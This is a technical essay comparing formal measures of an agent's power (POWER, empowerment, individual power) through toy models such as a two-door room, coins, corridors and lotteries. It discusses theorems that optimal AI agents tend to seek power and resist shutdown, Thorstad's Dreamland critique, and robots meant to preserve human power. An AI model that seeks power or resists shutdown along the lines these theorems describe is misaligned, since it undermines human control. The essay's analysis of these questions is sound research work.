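Thorstad distinguishes two readings of "most". From the agent's point of view, the vote among permutations of its rewards has no effect on behaviour. An agent acts on the goal it has, or on its uncertainty about that goal, and has no reason to care how it would act if its rewards were shuffled. From the outside, the vote is evidence about which goals an agent might end up with only if designers could easily have produced one permutation instead of another, which Thorstad says needs an argument. He imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values favour something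 other than helping, but that gives us no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to harm her.

Turner and colleagues concede that their vote gives every permutation equal weight although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward functions would train different goals into an advanced system, which would make the outside reading relevant. Their theorem does not establish this conjecture about training.

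The objection is weaker when the vote is used to compare power. A measure of power can describe what a situation makes possible without predicting what anyone will do in it, as in the case of the contented prisoner.

Another of Thorstad's examples does affect the comparison itself. In it, a designer replaces an AI system's off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the system does things like counting sheep. The system can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of whatever the system could do by staying out, so entering it tends to be optimal. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept the result, designers have an easy way to make systems harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, they give up the kind of counting that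 led them to expect resistance to shutdown.

The count of goals for and against the two-door room depends heavily on the alternative. When each goal is to reach one place, two goals favor the room and one favors a single off state. If the alternative is a Dreamland with 100 states, 100 goals favor Dreamland and two favor the room, although the system is just as cut off from the world in Dreamland as in the off state.

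## Describing the same situation in more or less detail

Whether Dreamland outweighs the two-door room depends on whether the modeler lists Dreamland's harmless states as a hundred places or as one. Every model involves a choice like this, because the world has no built-in division into states. Someone modeling a room, for example, has to decide whether to include the temperature, the position of the furniture or the time on the clock.

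Redescribing an agent's situation without changing what it can do should not change its power. Refinement adds detail by splitting states, and coarse-graining removes detail by merging them. If a measure meets this requirement, two analysts who model the same room at different levels of detail will agree about its occupant's power.

The requirement matters most when an AI system acts on the score. Heitzig and Potham list the choice of granularity among the possible faults of their proposal, because a system could settle on a convenient but inaccurate model and fall into "wishful thinking". They considered deriving their capability formula from axioms about model refinement, but those axioms would have needed complicated notation, so they chose the simplest formula that met their other conditions.

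### A coin on the garden wall

Suppose the original description of the two-door room left out a coin lying on the garden wall. A finer description replaces the garden with two states, one where the coin shows heads and one where it shows tails. In one version of the example, the wind flips the coin just before the agent arrives, and each side is equally likely. In the other, the agent chooses which side faces up as it walks in, and the coin then stays that way.

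The table gives the scores for both versions, calculated with final outcomes as goals, independent uniform rewards and γ near 1.

| Measure | Coin left out | Wind decides | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of reachable outcomes | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Summed reachability | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Empowerment, bits | 1 | 1 | 1.585 |
| POWER | 0.667 | 0.646 | 0.750 |
| Individual power (ζ = 2), bits | 1 | 0.585 | 1.585 |

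No measure gives the same score in all three columns. When the wind determines how the coin lands, the count rises because there is one more outcome. Summed reachability stays at 2, since the agent can reach each garden state with probability 1/2 and the cellar with probability 1. Empowerment stays at 1 bit because an observer who sees either side of the coin can infer that the agent took the left door, but learns nothing more about what the agent did from which side it is.

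POWER falls because the agent can no longer choose which garden reward it gets. Its expected reward in the garden is W, the average of two independent draws, which tends to be closer to 1/2 than a single draw. The garden is therefore less often much better or much worse than the cellar, so the agent gains less by choosing between them. On average, the larger of W and the cellar's reward is (1 + the average of W²) / 2. The average of W² is 7/24, so POWER is 31/48, or about 0.646. Without the coin, the corresponding average is 1/3 and POWER is 2/3.

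Individual power falls because the formula squares each probability. The two garden states contribute 1/4 each, whereas the undivided garden contributed 1, so the score is log2 1.5. With ζ = 1 the split would not change the score, but Heitzig and Potham's reliability axiom rules that value out.

Finer splits make these effects larger. If an analyst divides both the garden and the cellar into 100 equally likely versions that the agent can't control, the agent can still choose between the garden and the cellar as before. But POWER drops to about 0.516, barely more than the 1/2 of a dead end, and individual power drops to −5.6 bits.

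When the agent decides, every score rises, but this less obviously violates the requirement. A defender of the measures could say that the finer description corrects the first one, which left out something the agent can do, since the agent could use the coin to leave somebody a message.

But any real place contains an enormous number of such details, so the score depends on how many of them an analyst records. With ten coins on the wall, the two-door room has 1,025 outcomes and slightly more than 10 bits of empowerment. A building with a thousand doors to a thousand different places has 9.97 bits if the analyst doesn't record the coins in those places. POWER and individual power also rank the two-door room above the building.

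The vote among permuted goals also depends on how the situation is described. When each goal rewards exactly one place, the two-door room beats the attic 2–1. Now suppose the description includes a die in the attic, which a draught rolls as the agent arrives. The attic becomes six states, one for each result of the roll. An agent bound for the attic reaches each of these with probability 1/6, while an agent in the room never reaches any of them, so the attic wins 6–2. If each goal instead rewards every state except one, the room wins six votes and ties the other two. The relation defined by Turner and colleagues ranked the room above the attic before the die was included, but it now leaves the two unranked because these votes disagree.

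Splitting one time step into two can also change a score, though this is easier to correct. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an analyst describes walking through a door as two steps instead of one. Summed reachability falls from 1.8 to 1.62, and individual power falls from 0.70 to 0.39 bits. Both scores return to their old values if the analyst raises γ to 0.949, the square root of 0.9, so that the same amount of time has the same discount.

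### Why merging states never raises empowerment

Empowerment moves in only one direction when an analyst merges states and leaves the actions alone. Let S′ be the later state in the detailed description and T the same state after merging. For any distribution over actions,

I(A; S′) = I(A; T) + I(A; S′ | T).

The last term is the information that the detail carries about the action once an observer knows the merged state. It can't be negative, so the detailed state carries at least as much information about the action as the merged one. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The inequality holds for every distribution over actions, including the one that maximises I(A; T), so the detailed description has at least as much empowerment as the merged one.

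For example, suppose the agent controls the coin and brings about each of the three outcomes a third of the time. The detailed state carries 1.585 bits of information about the agent's action. Merging the two garden states reduces this to 0.918 bits. The lost 0.667 bits are from the coin, which contributes one bit in the two thirds of cases where the agent is in the garden. The agent could raise the 0.918 bits to 1 by going to the garden only half the time, but no mix of actions recovers all 1.585 bits.

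When the wind controls the coin, the last term is 0 for every mix of actions, so merging leaves empowerment unchanged. Empowerment therefore satisfies the requirement for details that the agent has no influence over. Merging the two sides of the wind's coin raises both POWER and individual power, while merging the two sides of the agent's coin lowers both.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Since 2013 they have argued that a coarser description of a system can contain more causal information than a detailed one, an effect they call causal emergence. Their measure, effective information, is the mutual information between interventions on a system and their effects when all the interventions considered are equally likely.

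A panel has eight buttons, seven of which open the garden door and one the cellar door. If someone presses each button equally often, the garden door opens seven times in eight, and the outcome carries only 0.54 bits of information about which button was pressed. Merging the seven garden buttons into a single intervention, "press a garden button", leaves two interventions. Giving each probability 1/2 raises effective information to 1 bit.

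The rise does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because merging changes how often someone presses each original button, raising the cellar button's share from 1/8 to 1/2. Empowerment is 1 bit in both descriptions, since its definition already allows the agent to press the cellar button half the time. Merging actions cannot raise empowerment, because any mix of the merged actions is also a mix of the original ones. In later work, Hoel compared a good choice of coarse states to a code that uses more of a channel's capacity.

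### Differences too small to matter

Some descriptions can be refined without limit. Suppose an agent can slide a marker to any point on a shelf one metre long. If the analyst records the marker's position to the nearest centimetre, there are about 100 positions and 6.6 bits of empowerment. Recording it to the nearest millimetre gives 10 bits, and each further decimal place adds 3.3 bits. Going from centimetres to millimetres also raises POWER with independent rewards from 100/101 to 1000/1001, and further refinement brings it closer to 1, the maximum reward.

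Ji and colleagues use this to prove that empowerment can be infinite in a continuous space. They define the later state as the state at a random time. In their example, the agent is still where it started with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise its position identifies the skill it chose. If we divide the range of skills into n equal segments, the later state carries at least γ × log2 n bits of information about the skill, and n can be as large as we like.

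They then show that all this information can fit into a tiny region. If the agent can reliably reach any of K target states within a distance ε of some central point, its empowerment is γ × log2 K, for any number K. A smooth goal is one where the rewards of any two states differ by no more than the distance between them. Any two targets are at most 2ε apart, so their rewards under a smooth goal differ by at most 2ε, and the average rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

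If 1,024 targets lie within a millimetre of a point, with distances in metres and γ = 0.9, the agent has 9 bits of empowerment but gains at most 0.0018 by choosing the best target instead of the worst. Adding more targets within that distance increases empowerment without limit but doesn't change the maximum gain.

This does not contradict the minimum average reward per bit that Ji and colleagues proved for finite models, because that result assumes independent rewards. With independent rewards on a finely divided shelf, a goal may give one position a high reward and the position right next to it none.

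Physical noise limits empowerment without anyone having to judge which differences matter. If the marker lands at a random point within half a centimetre of where the agent aimed, empowerment is log2 101, or 6.7 bits, however finely the analyst records the marker's position. But a machine that can place the marker to within half a micrometre gets about 20 bits, twice as many as an agent with a thousand doors, even though it can only move a marker along a shelf.

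Some versions of empowerment use the agent's perceptions as the later state, so sensors that read to the nearest centimetre set a similar limit. What the agent can perceive then determines which differences count, and this is a poor guide to importance. Someone who can air a room controls whether carbon monoxide builds up in it, but she can't smell the gas, so her senses register no difference until she falls ill. A laboratory balance, by contrast, registers differences in weight that nobody will ever care about.

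### Deciding which details count

Suppose the garden contains a valve that turns a village's water supply on or off, instead of the coin. The model has the same three outcomes, the same actions and the same probabilities as when the agent controls the coin. Any formula that uses only these must give the same score in both cases, so if control of the coin adds nothing to the score, neither does control of the valve.

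Heitzig and Potham deliberately use information that is mostly structural in this sense because they think an AI system can infer it robustly. Treating the valve differently from the coin requires additional information about which differences matter, and the proposed repairs add it in different places.

We can define rewards or goals on coarse features. POWER then stays at 2/3, as with the two near-identical gardens, whether the wind or the agent controls the coin. To compute individual power, we can treat the two garden states as a single goal, as Heitzig and Potham do when they group outcomes into blocks to argue for ζ = 2. The score is then 1 bit in every column of the table. The analyst has to choose the features or blocks, and would have to choose differently for the valve.

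The analyst can assume that only some goals depend on a detail. If one goal in a hundred depends on the coin and the agent controls it, POWER is 0.6675, only slightly more than 0.6667. The analyst would give much more weight to goals that depend on the valve.

Another repair, from Ji and colleagues' model, adjusts the rewards when a state is split. Each state has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the variance of a state's reward is 1 divided by its weight. Splitting a state into two equal parts gives each part half the weight and twice the variance, so the average of the two new rewards has the same variance as the old reward. J is the average reward of an agent that learns its goal before choosing a skill. In the two-door room, J stays at 0.80 when the wind controls the coin.

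This adjustment works only if the analyst knows that the two garden states are halves of one place. Someone who starts from the detailed description and gives all three states equal weight gets a J of 0.85. It also doesn't help with details the agent controls. If the agent sets the coin, J rises to 1.54, almost twice its original value, even with the garden's weight correctly divided.

Heitzig and Potham's appendix takes the opposite approach and removes the separate list of goals. They worry that such a list distorts the score because some goals come in many more variations than others, and that somebody could manipulate it. Their alternative makes every state a goal, so that the list follows automatically from the model. When the model branches like a tree, individual power then satisfies

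2^I(s) = 1 + the sum, over possible next states s′, of (γ × p(s′))^ζ × 2^I(s′),

where p(s′) is the probability that the person reaches s′ next if she tries to. This is also cheaper to compute, because there is no longer a sum over goals.

The repair moves the problem from the list of goals to the list of states, as their earlier paper's warning about single-state goals would suggest. With ζ = 2, no discounting and every state as a goal, the two-door room scores 1.58 bits. Splitting the garden into two states, one for each result of a coin flip, changes the score to 1.32 if the wind decides the result and 2 if the person does. The direction of the error also depends on how the analyst orders the events. If the person enters the garden before the wind flips the coin, the garden remains a state, with heads and tails as two further states after it, and the uncontrolled coin raises the score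 to 1.81 bits.

An analyst could also keep small differences from counting by defining a distance between states and allowing only smooth goals, as in Ji and colleagues' result, so that nearby states have nearly the same reward. It is hard to find a distance that matches importance. Physical distance does not match it, since signing a contract moves only a little ink but can transfer ownership of a house.

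Ji and colleagues interpret empowerment using a temporal distance, which roughly measures how long the agent takes to get from one state to another. This distance can be calculated without deciding what matters, because it depends only on how the agent can move through the model. If the agent can turn the coin over whenever it likes, heads and tails are close together, as we would want. But if the coin stays as the agent first leaves it, the agent can't get from heads to tails, and they are as far apart as the garden and the cellar. The distance can also be too small. If the agent can open and close the valve at will, a village with water and a village without it are only one step apart.

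## How the time horizon and the discount rate reverse rankings

Measuring power requires deciding how far ahead to look, by choosing n for empowerment or γ for graded reachability, individual power and POWER. In most of the examples so far, every outcome was one step away, so this issue did not arise. When options lie at different distances, the choice of n or γ can determine which of two situations ranks higher.

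### A corridor to a larger choice

An agent in the two-door room can choose between two outcomes immediately. In a corridor, every action leads one step later to a hall with three doors, each of which always opens onto a different place the agent can never leave. The corridor therefore offers one more outcome than the room, but with a delay of one step.

At a horizon of one step, the room's empowerment is 1 bit and the corridor's is 0 bits. At a horizon of two or more steps, the room's empowerment is still 1 bit, but the corridor's is 1.585 bits.

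The other measures also reverse their rankings, as the formulas here show. In these formulas, every place except the starting one counts as a target or goal, and rewards are independent and uniform.

- Summed reachability is 2γ for the room and γ + 3γ² for the corridor, where the first γ comes from the hall.
- Individual power with ζ = 2 is log2(2γ²) for the room and log2(γ² + 3γ⁴) for the corridor.
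- POWER is 2/3 for the room and 1/2 + γ/4 for the corridor. After leaving the corridor, the agent spends a share 1 − γ of its discounted future in the hall, which is worth 1/2 on average, and the rest in the best of three places, which is worth 3/4.

The table gives the room's score first and the corridor's second.

| γ | Summed reachability | Individual power (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 / 0.57 | −2.47 / −3.13 | 0.667 / 0.575 |
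| 0.5 | 1.00 / 1.25 | −1.00 / −1.19 | 0.667 / 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 / 1.68 | −0.47 / −0.42 | 0.667 / 0.650 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 / 3.33 | 0.70 / 1.47 | 0.667 / 0.725 |
| Corridor ranks first above | 0.333 | 0.577 | 0.667 |

All three measures rank the room first when γ is below 1/3 and the corridor first when γ is above 2/3. In between, they disagree even though they use the same discount rate. The value of γ at which each measure switches also depends on the list of goals. If only the permanent places count as goals, reachability switches at 0.667 and individual power at 0.816.

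### Is a reversal a fault?

If the building will close after one step, the agent in the room can choose where it ends up and the agent in the corridor can't, so the room really does give more control. Similarly, a newborn could still take up many careers that are closed to an adult, but the adult can bring about far more over the next year.

A measure whose rankings never reversed would have to ignore time. The plain count of reachable outcomes ignores time and always ranks the corridor above the room, but its score would be the same even if the corridor took a million steps to walk. The requirement that rankings should not reverse when the analyst looks further ahead is therefore too strong.

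A weaker requirement is that the horizon should depend on the agent's situation, not the analyst's convenience. Turner and colleagues object that n-step empowerment ignores the agent's discount rate. There is some evidence that researchers choose the horizon arbitrarily. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) "informally determined" for each experiment the shortest look-ahead that produced the desired effect.

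Using γ solves the problem only if we know what γ represents. It can represent a risk that everything ends, with probability 1 − γ after each step. At γ = 2/3 the expected number of steps is three, counting the present one, so POWER ranks the corridor first if the expected number is more than three. That number is a fact about the agent's situation. But γ can also represent impatience, and then two people in the same corridor would have different amounts of power because one of them dislikes waiting. Impatience, like an attitude to risk, seems to be a matter of taste that a measure of power should leave out.

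A short horizon sometimes gives nearly the same ranking as a long one. *Empowerment* describes a 10-by-10 maze in which the agent can move in four directions or wait. Five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells. Cells with high scores tend to have a short average distance to all the others, although most of those lie beyond the five-step horizon. Later work found a similar relationship in random networks. This relationship fails when something important lies just out of range. In a world with a box that the agent can push, empowerment doesn't reflect the box until the agent can reach it within the horizon.

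### Empowerment that never settles

Letting n grow without limit does not always avoid the need to choose a particular n, because empowerment may not converge. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample, a state whose empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd. To construct a similar one, suppose an agent in a lobby must go to the garden or the cellar, and from either must return to the lobby. After one step it can be in either of two places, so the lobby's empowerment is 1 bit. After two steps it is always back in the lobby, so the lobby's empowerment is 0. It therefore alternates between 1 and 0 bits as n grows and has no limit. The garden has 0 bits for odd n and 1 bit for even n, so the ranking of the lobby and the garden reverses each time n increases by one.

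The lobby's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), which approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1. The agent gets the better of the two places on every other step and the lobby's own reward on the rest. The garden's POWER approaches the same limit but is slightly lower than the lobby's for every γ below 1, because the agent has to wait one step for its choice.

The alternation can also matter for an agent that seeks empowerment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs a case where the information a planned action sequence carries about the final sensor reading alternates in this way. A longer sequence changes only which states score high at which times, and the same policies remain optimal.

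Turner and colleagues' other example concerns two states with equal empowerment for every n. In a railway version, a traveller stops once, at a lake or in a forest, and then ends at a village or a port. On the first railway, the line through the lake ends at the village and the line through the forest ends at the port. On the second, the traveller can continue from either stopover to either destination. Both railways offer two places after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit in every case. But only the second lets the traveller stop at the lake and end at the port.

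POWER can distinguish the two railways. On the second, it is 2/3 for any γ, because the traveller picks the better stopover and the better destination separately. On the first, it is 0.617 at γ = 1/2 but rises to 2/3 as γ approaches 1, because the stopover's share of the traveller's future shrinks to zero. With γ set to 1, POWER would therefore fail to distinguish the railways, just as empowerment does.

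### Repairs to empowerment

Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could handle both examples if it covered the whole trajectory, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version does. The first railway has two possible trajectories and the second has four, so they would score 1 bit and 2 bits.

For the lobby, the repair depends on which policies the analyst allows. If the agent can make a new choice at each visit, its empowerment grows by 1 bit every two steps, without limit. Turner and colleagues propose considering only stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The agent in the lobby then has two possible trajectories at any horizon, so its empowerment is always 1 bit.

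A detailed record of the past can also give every state the same empowerment. As *Empowerment* points out, an agent that could sense every action it had ever taken could tell all its action sequences apart. Its empowerment would be the logarithm of the number of sequences, whatever state it was in. A prisoner who can only press buttons that do nothing would then score as high as someone outside with the same number of possible actions.

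Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, avoid choosing a single n by adding up the empowerment for every horizon. They multiply one-step empowerment by 1, two-step empowerment by λ, three-step empowerment by λ², and so on, where λ is at most 1. They say this removes the need to find the right horizon for each environment. The lobby's score no longer alternates with n, because it is now a weighted sum of ones and zeros. But the analyst still has to choose λ. Over a long period, the room scores 1 / (1 − λ) and the corridor 1.585 × λ / (1 − λ), so the corridor ranks first only if λ exceeds 0.631.

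Ji and colleagues need no horizon n, because γ controls the random later time in their definition. They prove that a state's empowerment measures the average time an agent saves in reaching future states by committing to a skill, so highly empowered states are central in terms of travel time. Their version also ranks the corridor above the room once γ exceeds 0.631, since the room scores γ bits and the corridor scores 1.585 × γ² bits.

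### What remains when γ approaches 1

Unlike n-step empowerment, POWER always converges as the agent becomes more far-sighted. Turner and colleagues prove that it is continuous in γ up to and including γ = 1, so a state with strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 also has more for every γ close enough to 1.

At γ = 1, POWER depends only on how often the agent can visit each state in the long run, so states it only passes through have no effect. The corridor therefore gets 3/4, whatever its length, and the room gets 2/3.

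How close γ must be to 1 depends on the situation. A corridor that takes k steps to reach the hall has a POWER of 1/2 + γ^k/4. At γ = 0.99, a 40-step corridor ranks above the room and a 41-step corridor ranks below it. For any γ below 1, a long enough corridor ranks below the room.

A worse problem with setting γ to exactly 1 is that POWER cannot distinguish between states if the agent always ends up in the same place. Suppose every place in the example has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of collapsing into the same ruin, where the agent stays. In the long run the agent is always in the ruin, so every state has a POWER of 1/2. Empowerment also tends to 0 bits everywhere as n grows. Summed reachability and individual power still rank the corridor first, because they count a place once the agent reaches it, even if it cannot stay. People's lives end too, so a measure of their power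 has to give some weight to temporary outcomes.

Scores can also become nearly equal when the agent can undo any move. In the maze, an agent with 100 steps could get from any of the 100 cells to any other, so its empowerment would be log2 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. Schneider and colleagues found nearly equal scores across their own grid at 32 steps. *Empowerment* calls this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent sees no difference between one situation and another. Yet the near tie seems correct as a comparison of long-run power, since an agent loses only time by making a move it can always undo. The near tie is a problem mainly for someone who wants the scores to guide the agent's next step.

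### Do far-sighted agents all want the same thing?

Even as γ approaches 1, some agents choose to have fewer options. This contradicts the claim, made by some people who discuss AI safety, that the aims of all agents converge in this limit on keeping options open, or even on taking control of everything. Suppose an agent that knows its goal must choose between the room and the corridor. With independent rewards, each of the five permanent places is equally likely to be its favourite. However far-sighted the agent is, it therefore chooses the corridor in only three cases out of five. In the other two, it prefers the garden or the cellar and chooses the room, which leaves it fewer options.

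Agents with different goals may share an interest in intermediate steps. If the room and the corridor are both behind a gate that is about to close for good, nearly every far-sighted agent will want to pass through it, but the agents will then go different ways.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves a limited link between empowerment and reward for a person who makes mistakes but favours actions with higher rewards. If γ is close enough to 1, her average reward over random goals is at least a constant times the square root of an empowerment score, computed from how she and her assistant actually behave. The result assumes a particular even-handed distribution of rewards. It guarantees a minimum only on average across goals, so it does not imply that empowerment is what any particular person wants.

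### POWER in gridworlds

Researchers have mapped how POWER changes with the discount rate in gridworlds, where an agent moves between neighbouring cells or stays where it is. They drew each cell's reward independently from a uniform distribution.

In a small maze with γ = 0.01, cells of the same type had about the same POWER, with junctions highest, corridor cells in between and dead ends lowest. This is because an agent that looks only one step ahead gets the best of the k cells it can occupy next, so its POWER is close to that of a room with k doors. This gives about 2/3 for a dead end, 3/4 for a corridor cell and 4/5 for a junction of three passages.

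With γ = 0.99, high POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Two junctions that had scored alike now had different scores, because one was at least 10 steps from a far corner while the other was within 7 steps of every cell. The same change occurred in a larger grid of 220 cells between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

The researchers coloured each map from its own lowest score to its own highest, which makes small differences look large. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Neighbouring cells in the maze therefore differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The maps correctly show where the highest-ranked cells are concentrated, but they give little indication of how much an agent loses by being elsewhere.

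In these grids, a cell's POWER never falls as γ rises, because the agent can always wait and so can stay in the best place it has found. But in the lobby, where the agent has to keep moving, POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

### Delays that affect all goals alike

Heitzig and Potham require only that a common delay not change rankings. Under their axiom of delay invariance, if one situation gives a person less power than another, it must still do so after all her capabilities in both situations are multiplied by the same γ, as would happen, for example, if she had to wait one step before entering either.

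The axiom rules out many formulas. Suppose we scored each capability C as C² + C³, added up the scores and took the logarithm. One goal that a person can attain for certain gives a sum of 2, and two goals that she can each attain with probability 0.75 give a sum of 1.97, so the first situation ranks higher. A delay that multiplies each capability by γ = 0.5 changes the sums to 0.375 and 0.387, which reverses the ranking. With C² alone, the delay multiplies both sums by 0.25 and the order stays the same. Heitzig and Potham prove that, given their other axioms, only powers of C with an exponent above 1 avoid such reversals.

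The axiom doesn't prevent the reversal between the room and the corridor, because the corridor delays only one of the two choices. It does rule out reversals caused by delaying both agents equally. Two-step empowerment, for example, ranks the corridor above the room by 1.585 bits to 1. If each is given a forecourt that takes one step to cross, two steps from the forecourt are enough to choose a place in the room but only enough to reach the hall at the end of the corridor. The room then scores 1 bit and the corridor 0, which reverses the ranking. POWER passes this test if the two starting places behind the forecourts have the same average reward, and so does the discounted empowerment of Schneider and colleagues when the period is long.

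Heitzig and Potham extend delay invariance to the combined power of several people. A robot that follows their objective would then make the same choices if all the consequences for people were postponed equally. They present this as a reason for the robot not to disempower people in the distant future. The extension assumes that the delay reduces everyone's capabilities by the same factor.

If people discount differently, delaying everything by the same amount can reverse the ranking of two arrangements. Suppose Ann has a γ of 0.9 and Ben a γ of 0.5. The first arrangement gives Ann 4 bits of power and Ben 1, and the second gives Ann 1 bit and Ben 3. With ζ = 2 and an inequality parameter of 1, the combined scores are 0.83 and 0.68 bits, so the first arrangement ranks higher. A one-step delay reduces Ann's power by 0.3 bits and Ben's by 2 bits in either arrangement. The combined scores become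 −1.05 and −0.16 bits, so the second arrangement ranks higher.

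## The best possible policy and what the agent can actually do

Suppose an official has drawn six lottery numbers out of 49 and sealed them in an envelope, and a player may now fill in one ticket. Only one of the 13,983,816 possible tickets wins, so the policy of filling in that ticket is certain to win. Yet we wouldn't ordinarily say that the player has the power to win. Turner and colleagues raise a similar case against their own measure.

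If an analyst writes the winning numbers into the model, the lottery gets the same scores as the two-door room. The player can reach two outcomes, her empowerment is 1 bit, and her POWER is 2/3 with independent uniform rewards for winning and losing. Her real position is closer to that of someone with a single door, because she will almost certainly lose whichever numbers she picks.

The error comes from the maximum in each formula. Reachability is a maximum over policies, and POWER uses the best policy for each goal. Empowerment is a maximum over distributions on actions, and it reaches 1 bit here only because the formula allows the player to choose the winning ticket with probability 1/2.

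The analyst can repair this case by modelling the draw as random. Every ticket then has the same tiny chance of winning, so empowerment falls to 0 bits and POWER to 1/2. This works because the player lacks a fact about the world, but it does not help someone who has all the facts and cannot work out what follows from them. A chess player knows all the rules, so there is nothing to average over, but nobody has worked out the best policy from the opening position.

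In a talk he posted as TurnTrout, Turner gave a more violent example. A person facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot probably still has a high average attainable utility, because some strange series of twitches might incapacitate anyone who saw it. Readers of the transcript debated whether such twitches exist, but the example only requires some escape that a perfect planner would find and the person never would.

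### Useful actions that the agent never finds

Turner and colleagues develop the objection in an environment where the agent has 10^(10^10) actions. From the starting state, half of the actions lead to a left state and half to a right state. From the left state, half of the actions lead to one permanent outcome and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth.

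An agent that tries actions at random soon learns how to reach both outcomes on the left and the common one on the right, but it has practically no chance of finding the two rare actions. Even a billion tries a second since the Big Bang would total fewer than 10^27. Ordinary POWER is higher for the right-hand state because three outcomes are available there, but this agent can choose between outcomes only on the left.

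To capture this, Turner and colleagues replace the best policy in their formula with, informally, the best policy that the agent knows about. Let pol be a function that takes a goal R and a discount rate and returns a policy. Then

POWER_pol(s, γ) is the average, over goals R, of (1 − γ) times the expected value of following pol(R, γ) from the next state onward.

If pol always returns an optimal policy, this measure equals ordinary POWER. The agent goes through three stages. At first it knows nothing and acts at random whatever its goal, so its score at the start is the average of a single reward. Later it knows everything except the rare actions and goes to the best of three outcomes. Finally it knows everything and goes to the best of five. The table gives these scores for independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, along with scores for the left and right states calculated the same way.

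| What the agent knows | Start | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

If an agent at the second stage went right to gain ordinary POWER, it would lose the only choice it could use. It does better to go left, where it scores 2/3 instead of 1/2. If it learned how to take the rare actions, its score at the start would rise from 3/4 to 5/6.

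The function pol does not have to be sensible. In the two-door room, an agent that trusts swapped signs always goes to the place it likes less, so it scores 1/3, which is lower than the 1/2 an agent with no choice gets.

Turner's version in the talk also takes the agent's past observations as an input. He suggested imagining a learning algorithm of about human ability and asking how well it could pursue many different goals from its current situation. Ben Pace, one of the questioners, said he had no good way to define which solutions a human can find. Turner proposed limiting the algorithm's data or stopping its search after a fixed time, but said he had no clean answer yet. Filan pointed out that many agents do not take a goal as an input. For example, a network trained to play an Atari game plays that game, and it is not obvious which policy it would follow if it had another goal. Turner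 replied that anyone implementing the measure would have to worry about this, but that separating the goal from the algorithm is still a useful abstraction for thinking about people.

### A model of how people choose

The formula for individual power contains no maximum because it uses a model of the person's behaviour. In Heitzig and Potham's example model, she follows a habit with some probability and otherwise makes a noisy choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value). An action's value is her estimate of the chance that it attains her goal, and β measures how accurately she chooses. She chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the action with the highest value when β is very large.

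With β = 3, a person in the two-door room takes the door to her goal about 95% of the time, and her individual power (with ζ = 2 and no discounting) is 0.86 bits. If she also walks into the garden out of habit one time in five, her chance of reaching the garden when she wants to rises to 0.96, her chance of reaching the cellar when she wants to falls to 0.76, and her power falls to 0.59 bits. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

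A delay can increase a person's measured power when the measure accounts for her mistakes. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants a robot to do either A or B, gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and has a γ of 0.99. Her individual power is 0.67 bits if the robot obeys at once, and 0.89 bits if it asks her to confirm and starts again when her answers differ. Asking for a second confirmation would reduce it to 0.88 bits, because the extra delay lowers her power more than the extra safety raises it. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, since empowerment does not account for her mistakes.

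The model of the person need not be purely descriptive. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the robot assumes that the person expects it to take the worst action it has not committed to avoiding. The paper states that this assumption is meant to shape the robot's incentives, not to be realistic. Under it, the robot can raise her measured power by making promises she can plan around. A score computed this way partly reflects a decision about how the robot ought to behave.

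### How many options to offer

The best menu size given earlier, (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), follows from the same noisy choice. With k options, each of the k possible goals has a capability of e^β / (e^β + k − 1), so a person's individual power is

I(k) = log2 (k × (e^β / (e^β + k − 1))^ζ).

A longer menu raises the first factor and lowers the second. The slope of the logarithm is proportional to 1/k − ζ / (e^β + k − 1), which is zero when e^β + k − 1 = ζ × k. Solving for k gives the formula. The table compares her individual power with the empowerment of the same menus for β = 3 and ζ = 2, where the best menu size is about 19.

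| Options | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 6.64 |
| 364 | 0.00 | 8.51 |
| 1,000 | −1.36 | 9.97 |

With ζ = 2, the score returns to zero at (e^β − 1)² options, which is about 364 here. A person with more options than that has less individual power than someone with no choice.

On the measures compared here, adding an option never lowers a perfect chooser's power. Heitzig and Potham deliberately give up this property because they want a robot that avoids overwhelming people with options, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

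The figure of 19 depends on how the robot presents the options. Suppose it sorts 361 options into 19 groups of 19, and the person first picks a group and then an option within it. If she is as accurate at each step as with a menu of 19, and the extra step carries no penalty, her power is 4.80 bits, compared with 0.01 bits for a single list of 361. If she foresees her own later mistakes, less is at stake in the first choice, so she makes it less accurately, and her power with grouping is 2.18 bits. In either case, the model limits the number of options she can handle at once more tightly than the total number.

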